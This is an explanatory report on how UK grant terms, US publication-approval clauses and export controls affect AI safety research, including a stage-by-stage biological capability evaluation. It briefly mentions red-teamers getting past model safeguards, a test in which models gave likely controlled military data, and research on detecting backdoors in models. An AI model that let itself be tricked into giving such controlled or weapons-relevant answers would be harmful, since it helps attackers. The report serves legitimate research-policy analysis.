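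This power could affect a safety team more than most grantees. Officials who fund a theoretical study of deception in AI systems may later decide that they need a working detector, and could rewrite the project to get one. The researchers could refuse only by leaving. ARIA, by contrast, asks for the grantee's agreement to a change, which the grantee may not unreasonably withhold (2.3), and both sides must sign the variation. ARIA still has the stronger position, but a researcher with a good scientific objection can rely on this clause. ARIA's *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2024), for companies that do basic research, has the same provision.

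Frequent reviews add to DSIT's influence by giving officials more chances to redirect the work. Its template provides for monthly reviews, compared with quarterly ones at ARIA and annual ones in the Cabinet Office model. After each review, DSIT may reduce the grant, redefine the performance measures, demand remedial work or end the agreement (6.2). Monthly contact can also help a team that wants advice from UK AISI.

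### Other funders and new owners

Several paragraphs cover match funding, meaning a third party's contribution to project costs that the grant does not cover. A grantee must tell the department about any match funding it has received, been offered or applied for, or intends to apply for, and must name the source (3.4). The department may refuse to allow it "at its sole discretion" (3.5), in which case the grantee may not accept the money (3.7).

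The model agreement also gives the government a say over match funding, so the principle is standard. The AI Security Institute told applicants that they could have co-funding if they declared it, and did not mention a veto. The veto has limited reach, because DSIT promised to pay all of a project's eligible costs, which leaves less for anyone else to match, and the paragraph does not cover a donor's separate gift to the laboratory. It would mainly affect a team that wanted to enlarge a government-funded project with, say, money from Coefficient Giving.

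Under paragraph 23.1.6, a grantee is in default if it obtains "any funding", even for another project, from a third party whose activities are likely, in the department's reasonable opinion, to bring the project or the department into disrepute. A donor that pays for alignment research may also pay for campaigns that ministers dislike, and if the department changed its opinion of that donor, many grantees could be affected at once. The rule is not special to alignment research, since ARIA has a similar clause (22.1(d)). ARIA's clause also covers money that the project's researchers obtain, and it does not expressly require ARIA to act reasonably.

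Another default clause, paragraph 23.1.9, allows the department to act if any director or employee of the grantee "otherwise brings the Authority into disrepute". A large university has thousands of employees, and the clause does not require a connection with the project or a reasonable opinion on the department's part. It also does not distinguish disrepute from criticism. A researcher who finds that UK AISI's tests miss an important danger should be able to publish the finding without wondering whether it puts the university in default. ARIA's list of defaults has no equivalent clause.

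The department may also act if, in its reasonable opinion, a change in a grantee's ownership raises national security concerns (23.1.14). The clause covers mergers, the sale of substantially all of a grantee's assets, and a change in the ownership of more than half its voting shares. It will rarely apply to a university. It might apply to a small safety organisation if a foreign AI company offered to take it over, and the organisation would have to tell the department as soon as it expected the change (11). ARIA's standard agreement includes the same ground for action (22.1(i)).

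Funders without a security remit also impose security conditions of this kind. ARIA reviews national security risks when it first screens a proposal. UKRI may use information from its grant holders to assess risks under Trusted Research and Innovation, its rules on security in research collaborations. It revised its standard terms in October 2025 to reflect these rules. A British researcher who chose research council funding over the Alignment Project would therefore still face security checks.

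### The bar on lobbying

A grantee may not spend the grant on lobbying (5.4.1). DSIT defines this as paying an outside firm or the grantee's own staff to try to influence Parliament, government, political activity, legislation or regulation. Read alone, the definition would cover a good deal of what safety researchers do when they explain their findings to officials. But the agreement expressly lets them charge for several kinds of public advice:

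- giving evidence to parliamentary committees (5.2.2)
- answering public consultations relevant to the project (5.2.4)
- contributing expert scientific advice to inform government policy, in a research grant (5.3.4).

Suppose a team discovers that AI companies' own tests often miss deceptive behaviour. It can charge the grant for writing the paper and answering a committee's questions about it, but not for a policy officer who spends a week persuading members of Parliament to amend a bill. It is less clear whether the grant covers a briefing that recommends compulsory outside testing, so a cautious team would ask the grant manager before claiming the cost.

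DSIT's bar on lobbying is standard in substance but stricter than the current *Model Grant Funding Agreement (MGFA)* in two respects. The MGFA permits lobbying that is directly relevant to the outcomes specified in the grant, but DSIT's template has no such exception. The MGFA also excludes "party political" activities, while DSIT's template excludes "political" ones (5.4.6). This difference could matter because whether governments should regulate AI is a political question but not necessarily a party political one. ARIA bars lobbying in almost the same terms as DSIT (5.2).

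All of these clauses restrict how the grant is spent, so the grantee may still lobby with other money. The burden falls mainly on organisations that combine research with advocacy, because they must be able to show which money paid for which hours. The department may audit them for up to seven years after the agreement ends (8.2). Wrongly claiming a lobbying cost is also itself a default, however small the sum (23.1.1).

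### Ending the grant

The most important power in the agreement is termination for convenience, which lets either side end the grant at any time, without showing any fault, on 30 working days' notice (23.6), or about six weeks. Paragraph 9.1 of the letter shortens DSIT's usual notice period by replacing "3 months" with "30 Working Days". UK AISI recommended that the projects it funded directly last four to six months, so the notice might cover a quarter of a short project, but much less of a two-year one.

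Either side can end the grant early, but the consequences are worse for the grantee. The department pays monthly in arrears. If the grant ends early, the grantee must return any money it has not spent or committed, and the department will not pay the cost of ending staff contracts (23.8). The department also accepts no liability for losses that result from termination (25.1). A university that hired a researcher for a year and lost the grant after four months would have to find the remaining salary or end the job. Both sides must try in good faith to settle disputes, but the procedure that starts with the grant manager does not cover disputes over termination or withheld money (24.2), which a grantee would most want to settle quickly.

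ARIA can also end a grant when the grantee is not at fault, but it gives 60 days' notice (22.6) and pays proven, unavoidable costs up to the maximum value of the grant (22.9 and 22.12). It may also pay the costs of ending the employment of staff whom the grantee hired for the project and named in the letter (22.13). Where ARIA has agreed to fund a whole doctorate, it promises to keep paying the student even if it closes the project early. These terms make it much less risky for a university to hire people with ARIA's money than with DSIT's.

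The agreements also differ on what happens when a researcher changes jobs. The AI Security Institute told applicants that the agreement would end if the researcher moved to another university. ARIA lets the old university propose a successor or agree to transfer the grant, subject to ARIA's approval (22.7).

If the grantee is at fault, DSIT may suspend or reduce payments, end the grant, and demand back any or all of the money it has already paid (23.2). If DSIT considers the default remediable, it must first give the grantee a reasonable chance to fix it (23.4). ARIA may reclaim the whole grant only for an unlawful subsidy or for bribery, fraud and similar offences (22.3). Under these terms, a DSIT grantee that wrongly claimed a lobbying bill could have to repay everything it had received, though a court might hesitate to enforce such a disproportionate penalty.

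The termination clause also affects publication. Under the published terms, an official who disliked a draft could not forbid its release, but the department could end the grant six weeks later without giving a reason. The team would keep its results and could still publish them. A rich university could accept that outcome, but a small nonprofit waiting for the government to reimburse a month's salaries might prefer to change the draft. The clause is routine, and ARIA has one too, but DSIT's short notice, payment in arrears and lack of compensation make the threat more serious.

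### Powers and their recorded use

DSIT and UK AISI wrote the template, the application guidance and the answers to applicants before they made any award. These documents can therefore show what officials intended, but not what they later did. In the table, "none recorded" means none recorded in these three documents. An outsider could ask DSIT's successor for more information under the Freedom of Information Act, which the agreement acknowledges (13.2). The Act does not cover ARIA.

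| Paragraph | Power it gives the government | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Change the project's scope or the size of the grant | None recorded |
| 3.5 and 3.7 | Refuse match funding | None recorded; officials told applicants that they could have co-funding if they declared it |
| 5.4.1 | Refuse to pay for lobbying | Officials listed lobbying as an ineligible cost; no rejected claim recorded |
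| 12.1 | Withhold consent to disclose information that belongs to the government | None recorded; officials said they would decide publication restrictions case by case |
| 17.3 | Use, publish and sub-license the grantee's material | The licence is part of the standard terms; no sub-licence recorded |
| 23.1.6 | Treat money from a disreputable funder as a default | None recorded |
| 23.1.9 | Treat an employee's conduct as a default if it brings the department into disrepute | None recorded |
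| 23.1.14 | Act on a change of ownership that raises national security concerns | None recorded |
| 23.6 | End the grant on 30 working days' notice without showing fault | None recorded; officials said separately that the agreement would end if the researcher changed university |

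## United States awards: publication approval and the exemption for open research

A researcher working under an American defence contract may need the government's written permission before publishing anything about the work. The British alignment agreement does not give the government this power. Whether the researcher needs permission depends largely on whether an official has classed the project as fundamental research, a category that dates from the Reagan administration. The category also affects whether the researcher can show unpublished results to a foreign colleague without first checking if this requires an export licence.

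### Directive 189

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was strengthening its military with American technology. They used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended, Physics Today reported in 1987. Several scientific societies protested, and a few began to censor themselves.

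The Defense Department and NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of whether scientific information needed controls. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the study. The Corson report of 1982 found that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the transfer.

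President Reagan settled the policy in September 1985 by issuing *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually known as Directive 189 or NSDD-189. It defines fundamental research as basic or applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely with one another. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, because companies and governments ordinarily restrict those results.

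Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires secrecy, the funding agency must classify the information, and it is supposed to decide whether to do so before it makes the award. The agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research unless a statute allows it.

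Reagan's officials described university research as a small but significant target of Eastern Bloc intelligence, and they expected the problem to become more serious as government, universities and industry worked more closely together. But they also thought that American security depended on scientific leadership, which depended on a free exchange of ideas.

The policy has limits. Agencies must periodically review their awards for possible classification, so an agency could classify a project that began as open research. Physics Today called this a loophole. The exception for statutes also allows restrictions under export-control law and any other law Congress enacts. Because the directive is a presidential policy, a later president could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

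No president has done so. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, and the Pentagon did the same for contracted research in a 2008 memorandum, reproduced in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. Ashton Carter, then a Pentagon under secretary, addressed the subject again in a 2010 memorandum. According to the First Amendment Coalition, he called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" when national security requires control. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) still treats the directive as current policy.

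### The disclosure clause in defence contracts

The main contract term on publication is *Disclosure of Information* (2016), clause 252.204-7000 of the Pentagon's procurement rules (DFARS). A contractor bound by it may not release any unclassified information about the contract or any related programme outside its own organisation. This applies to any medium, including journal articles, conference talks, code repositories and doctoral theses.

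There are three exceptions. The contractor may release information that is already public, or information that the contracting officer (the government official who manages the contract) has approved in writing. It may also release the results of a project that the officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

Directive 189 makes openness the normal condition of fundamental research, but the clause requires publication approval for everything until an official states in writing that the work is fundamental. A university without that written determination still has to ask for permission, even if it is confident that its work fits the definition.

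When the Department of Defense revised the clause in 2013, universities and others asked when a project should be determined to be fundamental research. Officials answered that the parties should define the project's scope while negotiating the proposal, and that the written determination should exist before the researchers start work.

Without a determination, the contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before the proposed release and must identify the information, the medium and the purpose. The clause sets no deadline for the government's answer, does not require an official to justify a refusal on any particular grounds, and does not treat silence as approval.

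Each subcontract must contain a similar requirement, and subcontractors must send their requests through the main contractor. A university group that tests models for a defence company would therefore depend on the company to forward its paper promptly. The company might dislike the results for commercial reasons, although the clause itself does not give it a veto.

*Class Deviation* (2026), from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), rewrote the procurement rules on information security but kept the clause. It requires contracting officers to include the clause only when a contractor will handle or produce unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". A contracts office can therefore object to the clause before arguing for the exception. For example, a contract to prove theorems about how neural networks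 generalise may never produce such information. These are procurement rules, so they do not automatically govern grants, though a defence agency can write a similar restriction into a grant.

### Controlled unclassified information

Research can receive the written determination as fundamental only if it involves no "covered defense information", which is largely controlled unclassified information held or produced for a defence contract.

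Controlled unclassified information is government information that is not secret but must or may be protected by an agency under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. It includes information that a contractor creates on the government's behalf. Technical information with a military or space application can qualify if the government controls its release, but lawfully public information does not.

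Suppose a team studies whether small changes to an image can fool a recognition model. If the team uses public photographs and a public model, it probably handles no controlled information. If the Pentagon then supplies marked footage from a surveillance drone to make the test more realistic, the project involves covered defense information and no longer meets the condition, even though the scientific question is the same.

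A team can also lose the status without receiving any protected information from the sponsor. The Department of War's definition covers information that a contractor collects or develops while carrying out the contract, if it belongs to a protected category. Measurements of how a particular military system fails could qualify even if the team produced them all. Researchers who want to publish should ask at the outset which data the sponsor intends to supply and whether it expects to mark any of the results.

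Controlled information also brings security costs. A contractor must protect the computers that hold covered defense information and report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. The Pentagon is also phasing in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, and may not award a contract to a bidder that lacks the certification level the contract requires. Until 9 November 2028, the office running a programme decides whether to require a level. After that, with some exceptions, a contractor will need one whenever its own systems handle controlled unclassified information or other contract information not intended for public release. A large university can spread these costs over many contracts, but a safety nonprofit with a dozen staff may have only one contract to cover them.

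### DARPA, IARPA and NSF

DARPA is a Pentagon agency, so its procurement contracts are subject to the disclosure clause and its 10-day notice period. In its calls for proposals, DARPA ordinarily asks applicants whether they consider their work fundamental research, but the agency decides. It can decide differently for different parts of one project, so a university's mathematical work may be fundamental even though the company leading the project is building something restricted. In that case, the university needs a determination that specifically covers its part.

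Two DARPA programmes on AI robustness show how the subject of research affects how freely its results can be published. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, which began in 2019, looked for general defences against inputs designed to fool machine-learning models. Such defences are useful to everyone, and the programme's teams published papers and released testing software and data for anyone to use. A later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, set out to build a team that attacks AI-enabled military systems to assess them. Researchers joining it can expect much tighter control of their results, because a list of attacks that work against a fielded system is useful mainly to an enemy.

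IARPA, the intelligence services' research agency, is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so the defence clause applies to its awards only if a defence office handles the contract, as has sometimes happened. IARPA has usually expected researchers to publish unclassified work without its approval, but has asked for a courtesy copy in advance and reserved the right to require approval where a paper might reveal sensitive intelligence information. Most papers are therefore subject to publication review, and a few to publication approval. No general rule sets IARPA's notice period, so applicants have to look for it in the programme announcement and the award.

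IARPA's TrojAI programme, which also began in 2019, developed ways to detect hidden backdoors in AI models. NIST published training data for the detectors and a public table of results, but withheld some test models so that teams could not tune their detectors to them. This did not prevent the teams from publishing their methods. IARPA has more reason to check what a paper reveals when a programme studies intelligence analysts' own use of language models, as the one behind NIST's bias task group does.

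NSF does not normally ask to approve papers produced under its ordinary grants. It expects grantees to publish their results promptly, acknowledge its support, and state that the conclusions are their own. A team with an NSF grant could therefore publish theoretical work on deceptive models as soon as it was ready. Under a defence contract without a determination, the team would have to wait for an official's reply before publishing the same work.

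The contrast is less clear for AI Forge, which NSF and DARPA run together, so applicants should find out which agency will issue the award. NSF's terms may also change. Whitman writes in *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research?* that NSF has proposed a sweeping rewrite of its rules for accepting, reviewing and managing grant proposals.

### What publication approval does to the export exemption

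Publication approval has a consequence under American export law that the award may not mention. The law covers knowledge as well as goods. If someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. This can happen when a foreign colleague reads source code, attends a laboratory meeting or learns to operate equipment. Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose, but people on student and work visas generally do.

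Most university researchers can ignore these rules because fundamental research is exempt. Section 734.8 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets out the exemption for dual-use technology, which has both civil and military applications. It excludes technology or software that arises from fundamental research and is "intended to be published" from the dual-use regulations. The exemption applies even if a journal does not accept the paper, according to *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers the rules.

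The definition depends on what the researchers have agreed to as well as on what they study. They must be free to publish without restriction, and must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Even a basic result, such as a new theorem about adversarial robustness, does not qualify while a sponsor can forbid its release. A laboratory can lose the exemption by accepting a veto over a paper, whether the sponsor is the Pentagon or an AI company.

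| Term in the award | Effect on the dual-use exemption |
|---|---|
| Sponsor checks a draft to protect patent rights, causing only a temporary delay | Exemption stays |
| Sponsor checks that a draft does not reveal proprietary information it supplied | Exemption stays |
| General reminder that export law applies or that the government may classify information | Exemption stays |
| Government may refuse permission to publish | No exemption until the government clears the results |
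| Non-US citizens may not take part, or may not see results before publication | No exemption until researchers have satisfied the restriction and can publish freely |
| Researchers or their institution decide to keep results proprietary | No exemption |

The exemption returns once the restrictions expire or the government removes them. This helps readers of the paper more than the laboratory, because a deemed export takes place when a colleague first sees the technology, often months before anyone has written a draft to submit for approval.

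It is less clear whether research remains exempt when the sponsor may only comment on a draft. It seems to qualify if the researchers are free to ignore the comments, but universities draw the line differently. The University of California treats research as no longer fundamental if the sponsor will use the review to consider withholding the results. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* is stricter and rules out a general requirement to hold a paper "pending review". It also counts unofficial restrictions, so on its reading a professor who promises a programme manager by email not to publish without approval would give up the exemption for the whole laboratory. SUNY Research Foundation's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions* warns that a university that accepts prepublication reviews may also lose a separate exclusion for information in the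 public domain. Researchers should therefore follow their own institution's reading, which may be more cautious than the regulation.

Technology designed for military use falls under a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Their exemption for fundamental research is in section 120.34 of title 22 of the Code of Federal Regulations, though some university guidance still gives its old number, section 120.11 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). University research also loses this exemption if the university or its researchers accept other restrictions on publishing the results.

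According to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, the arms exemption covers only research at accredited American institutions of higher learning, while the dual-use exemption can cover work done elsewhere. Many AI safety researchers work at independent nonprofits, which could not rely on the arms exemption for a project involving military technology even if they published everything. Results not yet available to the public may also need an agency's approval before they count as public, according to the same guidance.

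Neither exemption covers controlled material that someone brings into a project. If a sponsor gives a laboratory controlled technical data for fundamental research, the data remain controlled, even though the exemption protects the research findings.

### An example: a laboratory of six

In a hypothetical example, a university laboratory has three American citizens and three members on visas: a Canadian postdoctoral researcher, a doctoral student from India and another from China. The laboratory wins a one-year DARPA contract to make image-recognition models harder to fool.

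In the best case, the contracting officer determines in writing, before work starts, that the project is fundamental research, and the laboratory uses only public models and photographs. All six members can then share code and unpublished results, send drafts to co-authors abroad, and publish without needing permission.

Now suppose the contract contains the disclosure clause and nobody obtained the determination. The clause does not stop the three members on visas from seeing the work, because they belong to the university and it restricts only releases outside the university. But the government can refuse publication, so the results lose the export exemption until the government clears them, and the laboratory must find out whether the technology is controlled.

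A general method for training an image classifier is unlikely to appear on the government's lists of controlled technology. Losing the exemption makes the method subject to the dual-use regulations, but that does not necessarily mean it needs a licence. Unless a sanctioned country, a listed institution or a prohibited use is involved, all six can normally keep working together. They still need permission to publish, and the Chinese and Indian students may have to wait for it before publishing a thesis chapter.

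If the method depends on a controlled dual-use technology, such as the design of an advanced thermal camera, whether a licence is needed can differ for each person. According to Mayer Brown, it depends on the nature of the technology, the recipient's nationality and institutional affiliation, and the intended use. The Canadian would probably not need a licence, the Chinese student probably would, and for the Indian student it would depend on the technology. If the laboratory instead adapted its method to a military drone's sensor, the arms rules could apply. All three would then probably need authorisation, which the United States has a policy of refusing for China.

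Applications take two to three months or more, according to UT Martin, a campus of the University of Tennessee. The government may refuse them or attach conditions, and researchers have to curtail or change their activities while they wait. A three-month wait would take up a quarter of this laboratory's contract. During that time the laboratory would need separate code repositories and meetings, and the three Americans would have to do work planned for six people.

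The professor could have avoided most of this by getting a written determination at the start. But the determination would not have lifted the restrictions on the drone sensor data, and accepting those data would probably have prevented the professor from getting it.

### Proposals to narrow the exemption

Since 2025, Congress and the administration have focused on the people and institutions researchers work with. Most of their measures do not change the definition of fundamental research but limit who may take part in it or receive money for it. A project can therefore be exempt from publication approval and still be ineligible for federal funds.

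The security case is that a foreign government can gain a good deal from open research before anyone publishes it, by sending students, hiring professors or setting up joint institutes. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, released in August 2026, argues that some governments exploit open research to avoid paying for their own, and so strengthen their economies and armed forces at American expense. It proposes banning fundamental research funding for high-risk entities, including companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It also calls for automated vetting of proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects.

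In February 2026 two congressional committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor. According to Mayer Brown's account of the letters, about 58 of the professor's papers acknowledged support from the Department of Energy, and 31 of those were collaborations with a centre belonging to China's nuclear weapons research academy. The chairmen also raised allegations that the professor's NASA-funded work had broken a law against cooperating with China. Although the case concerns physics rather than AI, it shows the kind of collaboration that worries them.

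A restriction in force since fiscal year 2026 bars the Department of War from funding fundamental research that involves collaboration with an entity on its "Section 1286" list, which names foreign institutions and talent programmes that it considers a security threat. A robustness researcher with a co-author at a listed Chinese university has to end that collaboration or do without defence money for the project, even if the two intend to publish everything.

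Other proposals would go further:

- The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both chambers in September 2025, would bar federal money for fundamental research in collaboration with a broad class of entities. These include any Chinese university whose research supports national defence.
- The SAFE Research Act, which the House attached to its version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill, would deny federal science funding to researchers with certain ties to foreign adversaries.
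- Another section of the House bill would have stopped principal investigators on covered defence research from taking jobs with foreign entities of concern for three years afterwards.
- A draft amendment to the same bill would have required universities to track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left. Congress did not enact it.

The administration has also acted without new legislation. In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign partnerships, most of them with Chinese universities and military training institutions, as Hollingsworth (2026) reported for the Associated Press. It gave the universities until the end of the month to assess whether the partnerships exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and to end those that caused problems. Universities that failed to comply risked losing eligibility for federal research money. By October, institutions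 were cutting foreign ties in response, according to Peck (2026).

The House Select Committee on China welcomed the order and noted that many of the 30 universities had appeared in its investigations. The committee alleges that in some of those cases people tried to hide relevant relationships or gave officials incomplete or misleading information. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, wants other federal research agencies to adopt a consistent standard modelled on the Pentagon's.

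A proposed government-wide grant rule could extend the pressure to civilian funders. Its "domestic-first" test, as described by the newsletter MOTHERFUNCTOR!, would allow a research programme to include an international component only if the agency found it justified, consistent with the programme's objectives and in the national interest. Officials had reviewed about 165,000 comments by late August, and the White House planned for the rule to take effect on 1 October, according to *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026) from AIP's science policy newsletter FYI. An NSF grant could then still allow free publication but make it harder to include a foreign partner.

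Universities accept that the threat exists but object to the breadth of the response. AAU, which represents leading research universities, and other higher-education groups said in a joint statement that the SAFE Research Act was "problematically broad," duplicated existing requirements and conflicted with research security provisions Congress had already passed. In a separate letter, AAU and APLU, which represents public and land-grant universities, raised the proposed limits on researchers' later employment. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education resented the August audits' implication that universities were poor partners on security, and told ClearanceJobs that universities had helped create the list the Pentagon was using.

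There is a strong case for acting against concealed affiliations, since a funder cannot judge a risk that an applicant hides, but a weaker one for restricting openly declared collaboration on publishable work. The committee's investigations document ties between American and Chinese institutions, but a count of joint papers does not measure how much military advantage China gained from them. The Corson report does not settle the question in the universities' favor either, because it examined a different rival more than 40 years ago and its finding may not hold for China today.

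The export exemption has so far changed less than the funding rules around it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November interim rule, amends the part of the export regulations that contains the exemption. But the measures in its summary concern advanced chips, overseas data centres and the formal repeal of an earlier rule on AI exports, not fundamental research. For now, an American laboratory that accepts no restriction on publication can usually share its unpublished findings with every member of the group, whatever their nationality.

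## Export controls on tests of dangerous capabilities

A team that tests whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon has good reasons not to publish everything. Its test questions lose their value once they enter the next model's training data, and its examples of dangerous answers might help someone make such a weapon. But the fundamental research exemption from export controls depends on researchers being free to publish and intending to do so. A team that withholds material for safety reasons can therefore bring that material under export control, even if no official has classified it and no government has funded the work.

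Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argued that American companies could break export law by testing their own models in good faith, even if all the testing takes place in the United States. The deemed-export rule, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export, often affects evaluation teams because many of the leading biosecurity experts are Canadian, British or from the European Union.

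### The dual-use and arms regulations

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the dual-use rules, formally the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They apply to the information needed to develop or produce listed items, which include many pathogens and toxins.

An evaluator can share most of this information freely with colleagues from allied countries. BIS's *Part 742* requires no licence for the technology to produce most listed pathogens if the recipient's country belongs to the Australia Group, a 43-member body that coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons. Two toxins are exceptions and need a licence for every country, including Britain and Canada. Before a rule published in December 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), pathogen technology needed a licence for every destination.

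BIS decides the remaining applications case by case. It refuses a licence if the export would make a "material contribution" to a chemical or biological weapon, and it considers the stated purpose, the reliability of the parties and the recipient country's record. The stated purpose should count in favour of a real safety test, but an application for a Russian colleague would fall under a policy of denial.

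The State Department administers the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Category XIV of its munitions list covers toxicological agents, including biological ones, according to the department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016). The biological entries concern agents designed or modified for military purposes. Sharing controlled technical data about them with a foreign person requires authorisation in almost every case. The regulations contain exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents.

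The EAR normally determine a person's nationality by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the arms regulations count every country whose citizenship the person has ever held. A researcher who gave up Chinese citizenship to become British is British under the EAR, but both Chinese and British under the arms regulations.

Neither regime covers all sensitive biology. BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items* limits "required" technology to the part that is "peculiarly responsible" for a controlled characteristic or function. Working with a listed pathogen, entering a high-security laboratory or learning to operate a controlled machine is not in itself a deemed export. Much of what evaluators discuss, such as standard laboratory practice, should fall outside the controls for the same reason. According to one answer in the document's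 closing quiz, sharing technology during fundamental research requires a licence, but this contradicts the rest of the document and is probably a drafting mistake.

Two further rules apply even if nobody shares listed technology with a foreigner. Exporters need a licence for unlisted items if they know that the recipient will use them for certain weapons purposes, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowing them. The EAR also forbid Americans, wherever they are, to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that a good-faith evaluation does not breach this rule, which seems right, since the evaluation's purpose is to prevent such weapons. But BIS had not confirmed this interpretation when they wrote, and the penalties for a breach include prison.

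### A biological evaluation, stage by stage

Suppose a nonprofit in Boston tests an unreleased model for an American AI company. The team consists of an American biologist, a British red-teamer (someone who tries to get past the model's safeguards) and a Brazilian statistician on a work visa. Brazil does not belong to the Australia Group.

The biologist first writes 40 questions and an answer key. Questions from textbooks raise no difficulty, but one that relies on an unpublished technique might. The answer key is more likely than the questions to contain controlled technology, because it includes the technical information needed to answer them. If an answer falls under the EAR, the Briton can normally read it without a licence, while the Brazilian may need one. If it falls under the arms regulations, both need authorisation.

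The team then meets to agree on what a good answer would contain. BIS counts both conversation and the application of personal expertise to a particular problem as ways of transferring technology. This is probably the hardest stage to control, because the nonprofit can restrict who opens a file, but an expert who answers a colleague's question may realise only afterwards that the answer contained controlled technology.

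Next, the red-teamer questions the model. The team cannot classify the answers in advance, because the test is meant to find out what information the model can provide. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test by the Law Reform Institute, where two of the three Lawfare authors work. The institute, helped by a former State Department export specialist, asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about military items. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category of the munitions list. The institute did not build anything to check whether the information was correct. It also kept the categories secret, so the result does not show that the models gave controlled answers about biology.

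It is also unclear who counts as the exporter when a model generates a controlled answer. Just Security argues that the exporter is the company that deployed the model, because it controls who can use the model. The company might then be liable if the Brazilian statistician saw a controlled answer on its own system, even if the nonprofit had arranged the test. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so the company would not automatically be excused if a user had tricked the model into answering.

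The biologist marks the answers. A total such as 23 out of 40 contains no information about how to make a pathogen, so the statistician can analyse the marks without a licence. This reasoning does not extend to written comments, because a comment that explains why the model's plan would fail, and what would have worked, could be more useful to an attacker than the model's answer.

Finally, the nonprofit writes a report. A public summary with overall scores is unlikely to contain controlled technology, but the company also needs the worst answers and the prompts that produced them, and some of its safety staff are probably foreign nationals. Sending the full report to UK AISI in London would be an export in the ordinary sense. More transfers may follow, because engineers who repair the safeguards have to see how they failed.

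A single test could therefore need several authorisations from two agencies. Companies usually test for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks at the same time, and Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* lists two more bodies that administer nuclear export rules, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department.

### Published information and its limits

The simplest way to keep an evaluation outside both regimes is to use information that is already public. Under the EAR (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), information is published once it is available without restrictions on passing it on, for example on an open website. The provision also covers a manuscript or dataset submitted to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, provided the author intends to make it public if they accept it. If the Boston team intended to publish its whole answer key in a paper, it could send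 a draft to a co-author in Brazil without an EAR licence.

The arms regulations are stricter than the EAR. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.34* (2022) lists the routes into the "public domain", including bookshops, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. Posting on a website is not among them, though a government agency can approve public release in any form. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* explains that anyone free to disclose information can make it public under the EAR, while the arms regulations require a listed route or the State Department's explicit authorisation. A team therefore cannot make controlled military data public just by posting them online. However, the definition of technical data in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in schools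 and universities, so many basic questions are not controlled.

It is harder to tell whether export controls cover a model's answers. Developers train their models largely on public text, but Just Security gives two good reasons to doubt that this makes the answers public. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single document contains, and a reply to one user is not available to the general public. An answer that repeats a textbook should still fall outside the controls, since the information was already published. The status of an answer that assembles a workable plan from 20 papers is doubtful, and this is the kind of answer evaluators most need to find. The law does not define how far an answer must go beyond its sources before it counts as new information.

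These provisions favour publication even when it is dangerous. Under the EAR, a team that posted its full results online would usually remove them from control, but if it kept them confidential, it might need a licence to show them to one Brazilian expert.

### British export and academic vetting rules

British law controls much of the same technology, but generally only when it leaves the country. The Export Control Order 2008 and the dual-use rules that Britain kept from EU law require a licence to send listed technology abroad. They cover intangible transfers such as emails, shared folders and video calls. A phone call counts if the caller reads out a controlled document or describes it closely enough to have the same effect.

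Britain has no general deemed-export rule. If the Boston team worked in London, the biologist could normally discuss the answer key with the Brazilian statistician in the office without a licence, but might need one to email it to the statistician in São Paulo. The main exception concerns weapons of mass destruction. If someone knows that technology may be meant for such a weapon abroad, or the government has told them so, they need a licence to share it by any means, even in conversation inside Britain. An evaluator's own purpose should not trigger this rule, but a recipient's purpose might.

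Britain's controls on listed items exempt technology in the public domain and basic scientific research. The research exemption covers work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than for a specific practical aim. It is narrower than the American category of fundamental research, which includes applied work, and it depends more on the purpose of the research than on the intention to publish. A test that helps a company decide whether to release a model has a practical aim, so it fits the exemption poorly. A study of how neural networks store scientific facts would fit better.

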